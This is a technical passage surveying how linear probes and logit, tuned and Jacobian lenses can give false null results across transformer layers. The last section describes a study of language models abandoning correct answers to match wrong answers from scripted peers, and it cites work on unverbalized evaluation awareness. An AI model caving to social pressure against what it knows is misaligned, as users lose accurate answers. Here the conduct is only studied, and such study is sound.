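where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Along a principal direction with variance $s^2$, the penalty multiplies the unpenalized weight by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, a direction with variance 0.01 keeps about 1 percent of its weight. After a hundredfold rescaling its variance is 100, and it keeps 99 percent.

If every weight shrinks by the same factor, the ranking of the examples doesn't change and neither does the AUROC. When the variances differ, the weights can shrink by different factors, which can change both. If $\lambda$ is much larger than all the variances, $w$ points almost exactly along $\mathbb E[h\,y]$, the direction from one class mean to the other, and the probe doesn't adjust for how the dimensions vary and correlate. If $\lambda$ is much smaller, it does. A layer sweep that uses one $\lambda$ throughout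 can therefore compare two different kinds of probe.

Harvey and colleagues note that shifts and rotations don't affect the accuracy of a linear decoder with an offset and an L2 penalty. Both leave the length of the required weight vector unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does affect the decoder's accuracy.

Coordinates also matter when training stops early. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, solve the case of gradient descent on a squared loss with very small steps. If the weights start at zero, the weight along principal direction $i$ after training time $t$ is

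$$w_i(t)=\left(1-e^{-s_i^2t}\right)w_i^{*},$$

where $w_i^{*}$ is its final value. Take two directions with variances of 1 and 0.001. At $t=5$, the weight along the first has reached 99.3 percent of its final value and the weight along the second only 0.5 percent. A higher learning rate would speed up the slow direction, but plain gradient descent diverges if the steps are too large for the direction with the most variance. Optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight soften this problem without removing it.

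Wadia and colleagues point out that when there are more examples than dimensions, the squared loss has a single optimum whose predictions don't depend on the coordinates. When there are fewer, as with the 85 prompts in the Gemma experiment, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest of them, and which one is shortest depends on the units of each dimension. A change of coordinates can therefore change the held-out score of even an unpenalized, fully trained probe.

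### Norms that grow with depth

The norm of a vector is its length. When a module adds an update $u$ to the stream, the squared norm becomes

$$\lVert h+u\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2+2\,h\cdot u+\lVert u\rVert^2.$$

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that this additive structure tends to make norms grow with depth unless the updates systematically point against the current stream. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), the norm grew over the analyzed layers by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The hundredfold difference in the example above is exaggerated, but a factor of 4.4 still makes a fixed penalty about 19 times heavier at the earliest of these layers than at the last.

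This growth has little effect on the model's own computation, because each module normalizes the stream before reading it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that even a single coordinate can grow very large without much changing what the next block computes. But a probe on the raw stream has no such normalization. How much the stream grows depends on the architecture. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes designs that limit the growth, for instance by scaling the normalized input of each block by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$.

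*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how growing norms can produce a false difference between layers. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer language model with public training checkpoints, to tell morally loaded sentences ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman"), then added random noise to the activations and recorded the noise level at which accuracy fell below 0.6. At the last early checkpoint studied, late layers tolerated 7.1 times as much noise as early ones, so they seemed to encode the distinction more robustly.

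But the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the activations grew about eightfold with depth, from 0.13 to around 1.0, so the same noise was much larger relative to the activations in early layers. When he rescaled every layer to an RMS of 1 and retrained the probes, the ratio stayed near 2 throughout training. He doesn't claim that the remaining gap reflects a real difference in robustness, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the shape of its covariance, which still differs between layers.

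The same probes had high accuracy at every layer, averaging about 0.95. They had no weight penalty and the task was easy, so an eightfold change in scale evidently did little to reduce their accuracy. Norm growth mostly causes problems for procedures with a fixed penalty, learning rate or noise level.

### Uneven directions and dominant dimensions

Activations are anisotropic if they spread unevenly over directions. This can happen in two ways, which affect a probe differently. The vectors may share a large mean, so that they all point roughly the same way. A probe with an offset can compensate for this, since subtracting the mean only shifts the activations. Alternatively, the variance around the mean may be concentrated in a few directions, in which case the problems with penalties and slow training apply.

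*Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal et al., 2026) measures this unevenness by the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the activation matrix. A probe needs a large weight to change its output by a given amount along a direction with a small singular value, and a large weight can amplify noise from a small sample. The paper connects high condition numbers with two older findings about contextual encoders such as BERT: the anisotropy that Ethayarajh (2019) described, and the few dominant coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called "rogue dimensions".

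More recent measurements suggest that both features persist. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and notes that the norm of the stream is unevenly distributed across coordinates. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) measured how many directions the value vectors effectively use in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. These vectors, which attention modules average to produce their output, scored 0.44, compared with about 0.88 for isotropic random vectors. The value vectors are a linear function of the normalized stream, though the score doesn't measure the stream itself.

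Batra and colleagues caution that a poor condition number doesn't determine how well a probe will do, because the labels, the loss and the penalty matter too. In their tests on encoders, choosing the layer with the lowest condition number gave worse results on average than using the last layer.

One dominant dimension can cause a false null. Suppose, for example, that the activations have two coordinates. The first has a mean of $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The second is unrelated to truth and has a standard deviation of 100. A common kind of probe uses the difference between the class means as its weight vector. With 100 training statements per class, the difference in the first coordinate will be close to 2. The true difference in the second is zero, but sampling error will typically make the measured difference around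 14, positive or negative.

| Weights | Gap between class scores | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means: $(2,\ 14)$ | 4 | 1,400 | 0.50 |
| The same, divided by each coordinate's variance: $(8,\ 0.0014)$ | 16 | 4 | 0.998 |

The label is almost perfectly readable, but the difference-in-means probe scores at chance because random variation in the second coordinate is much larger than the signal. Standardizing both coordinates before taking the difference gives an AUROC of 0.997, nearly as good as dividing by the variance.

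*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses difference-in-means directions to trace how a model computes a concept, but corrects them for within-class covariance before measuring accuracy. Without the correction, a reader might mistake low accuracy for evidence that the layer has little information about the concept.

### Massive activations and the attention-sink study

Massive activations are an extreme case of dominant dimensions, confined to a few tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), summarizing 2024 work by Sun and colleagues, describes them as a handful of coordinates thousands of times larger than the rest. They often occur at attention sinks, tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention regardless of their meaning. The weights in a standard attention head must add up to 1, so a head with no relevant tokens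 to attend to must still distribute that weight among tokens, and much of it goes to the first one.

Kim and colleagues compared Qwen-1B models with and without a gate on the output of each attention head. The gate multiplies each entry of the output by a number between 0 and 1, so a head can add almost nothing to the residual stream when its output isn't useful. In earlier work, such a gate had reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. The largest coordinate they observed was 17,536 without the gate, at the first token in layer 8, and 378 with it.

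In the ungated model, the largest token norm at each layer averaged 11,854.5 and the largest single coordinate averaged 11,839.5, so nearly the whole length of the most extreme vector came from one coordinate. Massive activations develop during training. In an ungated Pythia-410M model, the average largest coordinate rose from 8.7 to 320 over 56 checkpoints.

To test whether attention sinks make a model lose information, Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer of both Qwen models to predict the next token. They used WikiText-2 text in sequences of up to 128 tokens and measured the probes' cross-entropy on a test set. They first trained the probes on raw activations for one pass through the data. From layer 8 to layer 28, where the ungated model has its massive activations, its probes did far worse than the gated model's, and worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

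Even without a second model for comparison, there were two reasons to doubt that the ungated model's probe results meant it loses information about the next token at layer 8. Training had left the probes worse than a probe with all its weights at zero, which guesses uniformly. The model also predicts the next token after its last layer, so by the data processing inequality every layer had to contain that information.

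The researchers then standardized each dimension and trained new probes for one pass, as before. This closed most of the gap. The rest was in layers 8 to 17, where the first token has a massive activation, and it disappeared when they excluded that token. In a third run, they trained on standardized activations for up to five passes with a learning rate ten times lower. This largely closed the remaining gap even with the first token included, and the two models reached similar losses across layers.

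Standardization can't add information, and it leaves the class of linear probes unchanged, so the probes trained on raw activations must have missed information that a linear probe could read. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training on activations with such different scales, which fits the results: standardization closed part of the gap, and longer training closed more of it. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and the third run changed both the learning rate and the training time, so their relative importance is unclear. Still, the experiment convincingly shows a false null across about twenty layers.

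Standardization wasn't quite enough on its own, probably because a single extreme value can inflate a dimension's standard deviation. If one token in 128 has a value of 17,536 in some dimension and the others are near zero, the standard deviation of that dimension is about 1,540. After standardization, that token is still 11 standard deviations from the mean, and a difference of 10 between two ordinary tokens shrinks to 0.006. A probe then needs very large weights to use whatever the dimension encodes at ordinary tokens.

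A probe that reads only the final token usually avoids the first token's massive activation, while one that averages over all positions includes it. Excluding the first token doesn't always solve this, because Kim and colleagues also found attention sinks at later positions in the models they tested. Of those later sinks, 43 to 45 percent were delimiters such as periods, commas and newlines. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that mix standard attention with a linear form that takes less compute, the token with the largest activation changes between adjacent layers more often than in a model with only standard attention. It is safer to check which coordinate is largest at each read point than to assume where it will be.

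### Features that share directions

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, describe the consequence for a linear probe. Let feature $j$ have strength $z_j$ and direction $a_j$, and let the activation be the sum $h=\sum_j z_ja_j$. A probe for feature $i$ with weights $b_i$ then outputs

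$$b_i\cdot h=z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j).$$

The second term is interference from the other features. To keep it small, the probe's weights have to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions, but the features' directions can be close to each other. Suppose "cat" has the direction $(1,0)$ and "happy" has $(0.6,0.8)$. A probe with weights $(1,0)$, the cat direction, gives the strength of "cat" plus 0.6 times that of "happy". The weights $(1,-0.75)$ give the strength of "cat" alone.

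Canceling interference can require large weights. If the happy direction were $(0.99,0.14)$, the probe would need weights of about $(1,-7)$, with a squared length of 50 instead of 1.6. A weight penalty would shrink the weights that separate the two features, and the probe would be much more sensitive to noise in the second coordinate. Overlapping features can therefore make a label hard to learn even when a perfect linear probe exists.

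With enough features, a perfect linear probe may not exist. Suppose there are $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active in any one input. A nonlinear decoder can recover them all from about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder that works for every possible combination needs on the order of $k^2$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that adding an offset and a nonlinear activation function to the output of a linear probe doesn't help much. So features can be stored linearly, as a sum of directions, without being linearly readable. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls this non-linear superposition, as opposed to linear superposition, where a linear decoder is enough.

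Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, argues that this worst case is too pessimistic for the inputs networks normally handle. If the feature directions are random and the researcher asks only for a high probability of success on a given set of active features, then without noise it is enough to have

$$d\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

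dimensions, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest tolerable error and $\delta$ the probability of failure. With a million features, 20 of them active, an error of at most 0.5 and a failure probability of 5 percent, this comes to about 2,800 dimensions. The 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be enough.

Real features don't have random directions, though. Vompa notes that related features such as "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions, which helps a decoder when they occur together and can mislead it on an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July". Neither result is enough to determine whether a linear probe can recover a particular label from a trained model, since that would require knowing the model's features and their directions. The results do show that superposition can cause a null result that rescaling won't fix, because, as Vompa points out, rescaling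 the whole vector increases signal and interference together.

### Preprocessing remedies

The main remedies correct different problems, and only some leave the class of linear probes unchanged. With those, a linear probe trained on the preprocessed activations still tests whether the label is linearly readable from the original residual stream.

| Remedy | Same class of linear probes? | What it corrects | What remains |
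|---|---|---|---|
| Retuning the penalty at each layer | Yes | The effect of overall scale on the penalty | Uneven dimensions, slow training |
| Dividing a whole layer by one number | Yes | Overall scale | Uneven dimensions |
| Standardizing each dimension | Yes, if none is constant | The scale of each dimension | Correlated dimensions, outlying tokens |
| Whitening | Yes, if the covariance matrix is invertible | Unequal variance in every direction | Noise from low-variance directions |
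| Normalizing each token's vector | No | Differences in length between tokens | Uneven dimensions |

For a fully trained probe, retuning the penalty can exactly undo a uniform change of scale. In the hundredfold example, a penalty 10,000 times larger at the late layer gives the same predictions as the original penalty at the early one. But a single penalty can't suit both a dimension with a variance of 10,000 and one with a variance of 0.25, and retuning doesn't help if training stops too soon.

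Standardizing each dimension addresses both problems to the extent that individual coordinates cause them. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adopted it after finding that the variances of individual dimensions differed substantially between layers, which could make comparisons less reliable. The paper also notes that standardization can't change whether a concept is linearly separable, provided the probe has an offset.

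*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also standardizes activations before fitting a penalized logistic regression at each of 36 layers. Without this step, high-variance dimensions would dominate the fit, because low-variance dimensions need the largest weights and so incur most of the penalty. The paper says instead that high-variance dimensions would dominate the penalty, which is less accurate, but its procedure is sound. It computes the means and standard deviations on the training data only, then applies them to the test data and to any other dataset used to evaluate the probe.

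Whitening goes further and gives the activations unit variance in every direction, including directions that combine several coordinates. An L2 penalty on the weights of a probe trained on whitened activations is equivalent to penalizing $w^{\top}Cw$, the variance of the probe's output, in the original coordinates. This variance doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so whitening restores the invariance that an ordinary L2 penalty breaks.

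However, whitening needs plenty of data. Wadia and colleagues expect it to do little harm when examples far outnumber dimensions, and more harm as the number of examples falls toward the number of dimensions. If there are no more examples than dimensions and the researcher whitens the training and test data together, all the whitened examples have the same length and are at right angles to one another. No test example is closer to one class than to the other, so the predictions contain no information about the test labels and a null result is guaranteed. Whitening based on the training data alone allows some generalization, but much less than the raw activations would. The 600 prompts in the temporal-preference study would be far too few to whiten activations with 2,560 dimensions.

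Reducing the number of dimensions before correcting for covariance makes the covariance estimate more stable. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* does this by applying its correction within the 200 principal components that have the most variance. This restricts the probe to those 200 directions, so it could miss a label stored in a low-variance direction. The paper justifies the reduction by stating that the model's 2,304 dimensions substantially exceed the number of training examples, but it also reports 10,000 examples per concept, 8,000 of them for training.

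Normalizing each token's vector to a fixed length also changes the class of probes, because it divides every example by a different number. A probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ on the normalized vector predicts "true" when

$$w\cdot h+b\,\lVert h\rVert>0,$$

so its threshold in the original space depends on the length of $h$. Two activations on the same ray from the origin, one three times as long as the other, become identical, and no probe can tell them apart afterwards. The argument for normalizing anyway is that the model's own modules read a normalized stream, so the result may be closer to what the next module can use. For many tokens the difference may be small, since the seven models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* had tightly concentrated norms. At a token with a massive activation it is not small at all: scaling a vector with one coordinate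 of 17,536 to unit length leaves every other coordinate at less than one ten-thousandth of its original size.

For most layer sweeps, the best default is to standardize each dimension and retune the regularization penalty at every layer. This requires no more data than the probe itself, and if it raises a layer's score, the original low score was at least partly caused by the fitting procedure. Whitening is worth adding when there are many times more examples than dimensions, and per-token normalization is worth adding when the question is what the next module can read.

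## Reading every layer with a single fixed decoder

A researcher can hold every layer to the same standard by applying one decoder, with the same weights, to all of them, or by using one procedure to fit a separate decoder at each. A decoder with fixed weights can't adapt to a change of coordinates between layers, so it tests both whether a layer contains the information and whether the layer stores it along the directions the decoder reads. A null result doesn't show whether the information is missing or stored along other directions.

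### Moving a probe to another layer

The simplest fixed decoder is a probe trained at one layer and tested, unchanged, at another. Suppose the activations have two coordinates. Let $y$ be the label and $n$ an unrelated feature, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common. At layer 10 the activations are $(y,n)$. By layer 20 the model has rotated them by 90 degrees to $(-n,y)$. A probe trained at layer 10 has weights $(1,0)$, and one trained at layer 20 has weights $(0,1)$.

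| $y$ | $n$ | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer-10 probe at layer 20 | Refitted probe at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $(1,1)$ | $(-1,1)$ | $-1$ | $1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(1,1)$ | $1$ | $1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $(-1,1)$ | $(-1,-1)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $(-1,-1)$ | $(1,-1)$ | $1$ | $-1$ |

The transferred probe now measures $-n$. Its accuracy is 50 percent and its AUROC is 0.5. The refitted probe is perfect, so no information about the label has been lost between the two layers.

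A steady drift in direction across layers can look like information vanishing at one particular layer. After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the transferred probe outputs $y\cos\theta-n\sin\theta$. In this example, its accuracy stays at 100 percent up to 45 degrees and then drops abruptly to 50 percent, although its AUROC is still 0.75 between 45 and 90 degrees. At 180 degrees, the probe gets every example wrong.

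Residual connections make a clean rotation less likely than this example suggests. To produce it, the modules between the two layers would have to add $(-n-y,\ y-n)$, which both cancels the old coordinates and writes new ones. If they only wrote a second copy of the label along a new direction, the old probe would keep working. But nothing in the architecture prevents them from also writing other information along the old direction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the stream has no built-in basis, so each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to align with the unembedding.

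### The logit lens

A lens turns an intermediate activation into scores over the model's vocabulary. The oldest of the three in common use is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's own final normalization $N$ and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the stream at any layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_{\ell,t})=W_U\,N(h_{\ell,t}).$$

Applying the last layer's decoder to an earlier layer gives the prediction the model would make if every later module added nothing. This requires no training, but it assumes that every layer stores information about the output in the last layer's coordinates.

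This works reasonably well on GPT-2, where the readouts converge on the final prediction layer by layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it works much less well on several other models. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on the paper's example text. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers.

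They also measured bias. For each vocabulary token, they averaged the lens's probability over many positions and compared this with the average at the model's output. The averages could still match if the lens gave an earlier, vaguer version of the same prediction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers (measured by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions). For comparison, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by 0.0068 bits.

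By the data processing inequality, these failures can't mean that the early layers lack the information. Belrose and colleagues attribute the problem partly to representational drift, meaning that the model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. Their evidence comes from the covariance matrices $C_\ell$ of the activations, which they compared using

$$\frac{\langle C_\ell,C_{\ell'}\rangle_F}{\lVert C_\ell\rVert_F\,\lVert C_{\ell'}\rVert_F},$$

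a cosine similarity that treats each matrix as one long vector and so ignores overall scale. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The covariance also often changed sharply at the final layer, which is awkward for a lens that borrows that layer's coordinates.

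Covariance is indirect evidence about any one feature, though, because the covariance and the feature's direction can each change without the other. In the rotation example, the covariance matrix is the identity at both layers, so their similarity is 1 even though the transferred probe is useless.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens keeps the unembedding fixed but puts a trained translator in front of it, with a separate matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

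$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_{\ell,t})=W_U\,N(A_\ell h_{\ell,t}+b_\ell).$$

Belrose and colleagues initialize each translator as the identity and train it to make the lens's next-token distribution match the model's final one. The method assumes that an affine map can convert one layer's coordinates into the last layer's, which is exactly true if the two differ by a rotation. The map's offset corrects another weakness of the logit lens, which treats later layers' updates as zero even if their average is far from zero.

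Across the models tested, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and was much less biased. It also made it possible to measure cross-layer transfer, by applying the translator for one layer to the activations of another and recording how much the cross-entropy rose. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the increase was mostly small, especially between nearby layers, and it was larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). Moving a translator from a layer with the outlier dimensions to one without them raised cross-entropy more than the reverse.

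A truth probe may not transfer between layers as well as a next-token decoder, but the asymmetry is a good reason to test transfer from each layer to the other. Successful transfer supports a stronger claim than refitting would, namely that the two layers encode the label along similar directions. If the probe fails to transfer, only a refitted probe can show whether the second layer encodes the label in some other linear form.

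The tuned lens has a different limitation. It is trained to predict the model's output, so nothing in its training rewards showing intermediate steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, reports that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts that involve unspoken intermediate computation, and that it was less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting those steps.

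### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gets its translator from the model's own later layers instead of training one. A small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final stream at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. To first order, a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes this shift. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final stream per unit change in coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$. The lens averages these matrices and then applies the usual decoder:

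$$J_\ell=\mathbb E_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_{\ell,t})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,N(J_\ell h_{\ell,t})\big).$$

The average runs over a thousand prompts, all source positions, and all target positions from the source onward. On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes a general tendency to express a concept with how the model uses that concept in that prompt. Averaging over prompts and positions is meant to keep only the general tendency. Including later target positions lets the lens pick up words the model might say eventually, not only the next one.

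| Lens | Translator before the unembedding | Where the translator comes from | Assumption about coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | – | Every layer uses the last layer's coordinates |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell h+b_\ell$ | Training to match the model's output | An affine map converts between them |
| Jacobian lens | $J_\ell h$ | Average derivatives of the later layers | The later layers' average linear effect converts between them |

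*J-Space* (2026) shows how much the choice of decoder can affect the result in a small test on Gemma 3 4B. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is only one prompt, but someone using only the logit lens at layer 23 would have wrongly concluded that the model hadn't yet identified the animal.

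Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when an average of derivatives is a good translator. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the present and future final-layer vectors, as a function of the activation $h$. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

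and the right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$. So for Gaussian activations the J-lens uses the same matrix as a least-squares fit. Two kinds of error remain: the later layers aren't linear, and real activations aren't Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B both errors were larger the further a layer was from the output, and Yan and colleagues offer this as the reason the lens fails in early layers. That is plausible. Their formula for the total error is less convincing, since it adds a squared error in the output to a squared difference between two slope matrices, which is correct only if the activations have unit variance in every direction and no correlations.

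Averaging can also hide a dependence completely. Suppose the rest of the network computes $\lvert h\rvert$ from a coordinate $h$ that is symmetric around zero. The derivative is $+1$ for positive $h$ and $-1$ for negative $h$, so it averages to zero, and the J-lens would give $h$ no weight even though the output depends entirely on it. The best linear fit also has zero slope, so collecting more prompts wouldn't help.

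### Coherent layers and blank layers

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 25 evenly spaced layers numbered by percentage of depth. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they were coherent and often named concepts that appear in neither the input nor the output. In the final few layers, they switched to the next token.

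Several measurements put the boundaries in similar places. The excess kurtosis of the scores, which is high when a few tokens score far above the rest, was near zero through the first third of the layers and rose from there. Neighboring positions began to share the same top token at around that depth. Agreement with the model's actual next token was near zero through most of the early layers, rose slowly across the middle and jumped at the end. The sampled layers are about four percentage points of depth apart, so neither boundary is exact. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the transition is more gradual in some models.

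All these statistics come from the lens, so they can't show whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. To get evidence that doesn't depend on the lens, they replaced the embedding of a country name with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings and followed the activation through the network. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two countries as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them, so something in the model does change at that depth.

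But the same experiment also contains a clear false null. In the very early layers, the J-lens ranked neither country highly, even though the current token was the country's name, which the stream still encodes at that depth. *U-Space* (2026) reports that a variant called the R-lens, which changes how the derivatives propagate backward so that errors accumulate less, reads earlier layers more cleanly. This also suggests that the J-lens causes part of the early failure.

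Blank readouts also occur inside the coherent band. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read a passage set in the past. When the model only had to continue the passage, "past" never appeared in the readouts, although the continuation was in the right tense. When a question asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The model used the tense in both cases, but only the question led it to represent the tense in a form that the lens displays.

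The lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it has no single direction for a concept whose name takes several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases, but the basic lens may show such a concept only as fragments or related words, or not at all. They also tried to rebuild activations in the coherent band from the few most active J-lens directions, usually around 25. After subtracting what random directions could explain, these directions never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance. A linear probe can also use the rest. A blank readout for "true" and "false" is therefore weak evidence that a probe could not separate true statements from false ones at the same layer.

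### Comparing lens readouts with the full stream

In principle, a lens's scores for the whole vocabulary preserve nearly all the information in the activation. A vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so if the translator is invertible and the unembedding has full rank, the scores determine the translated activation except for what the normalization removes. Most of the information is lost by looking at only a few tokens.

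Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (*What do your logits know?*, 2026) measured this loss in three vision-language models. They showed each model an image and asked it to say in one word whether the image contained a certain object. They then trained probes to predict details of the image from the residual stream, from tuned-lens scores or from the model's final scores. They took the lens scores from every layer, either for the two top answer tokens or for all variants of "yes" and "no" (about 10 to 13 tokens). The table gives linear-probe results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two columns are for computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, and the third is for photographs where the question was about something other than a person.

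| Input to the probe | Color of the object asked about (accuracy) | Number of background objects (average error) | Whether a person is present (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Lens scores, all yes/no tokens | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Lens scores, two tokens | 0.62 | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Final scores, two tokens | 0.14 | 1.78 | 0.50 |

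With a dozen tokens per layer, the lens kept nearly all the information about the object in question and somewhat less about the background. With two tokens, it lost much more. Linear probes on the two-token scores were exactly at chance (0.50) for two of the four other background properties tested in the same model. Probes on the residual stream reached 0.67 and 0.65 for those two properties, so the chance results were false nulls produced by the choice of readout.

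The two-token scores still contained some of the information that the linear probe missed. When Fedzechkina and colleagues replaced that probe with a small convolutional network, accuracy at detecting a person rose from 0.75 to 0.90. The comparison with the residual-stream probe also favors the lens, because the lens scores came from all layers while the residual-stream probe used only one. Two lens scores from a single layer would presumably do worse.

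### Fixing the layers and the cutoff in advance

A positive result from a lens can become a null one depending on which layers researchers include, how high a word must rank to count, and what they compare it with. Some researchers take the layers from earlier work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) averages over the range of 38 to 92 percent of depth that Gurnee and colleagues reported, and *U-Space* reads each model at two-thirds of its depth. This prevents researchers from picking the layers that give the best result, but it assumes that the range carries over between models.

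In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) instead chose the layers separately for each model, using data kept apart from the test. They studied what happens inside a language model when it abandons a correct answer because others disagree. The model first completed a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", which requires an unstated intermediate step, Spain. Scripted peers then all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. If the model switched to Rome, Ni and Zou used the J-lens to check whether "Spain" was still readable at the position where the new answer begins.

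Ni and Zou scored each case as the fraction of the chosen layers at which the intermediate entity ranked among the top $k$ vocabulary tokens, minus the same fraction for a control entity. If Spain made the top $k$ at three of four layers and the control at none, the score would be 0.75. The control came from another fact of the same category and appeared nowhere in the conversation. They split the facts so that no intermediate entity occurred in both the development and test data, and they committed their choices to a file before running any model's test.

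They first tried $k=10$, but no layer of the first model met their standard on the development data, so they switched to $k=100$ and kept it. Their first rule selected every layer, excluding the final one, that scored at least 0.5 when the model had answered correctly on its own. In Qwen3.6-27B this selected only layer 62 of 64, where the J-lens and the logit lens did equally well. They therefore wrote a second rule, which required the J-lens to score at least 0.3 and to beat the logit lens by at least 0.25 when the peers agreed with the model. They used this second rule for Qwen3.6-27B and Llama.

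The table gives the scores for models that had switched to the peers' answer.

| Model | Layers | J-lens, $k=100$ | Logit lens, $k=100$ | J-lens, $k=10$ | J-lens, $k=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17–23 of 32 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

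With $k=10$, three of the four models would have given a null result on the same activations. The layer range also matters. In Qwen3.5-4B, the range borrowed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 would begin around layer 12, eleven layers before the score reached Ni and Zou's threshold. Averaging over those extra layers would pull the result toward zero.

The second rule, though fixed in advance, favors the J-lens because it selects layers where that lens already has an advantage. The fairest comparison of the two lenses is therefore in Gemma, for which Ni and Zou used the first rule. There, the J-lens did better at $k=100$. But when they compared ranks without a cutoff, the logit lens separated the entity from the control slightly better. This didn't show up at $k=100$ because the logit lens mostly ranked the entity outside the top 100.

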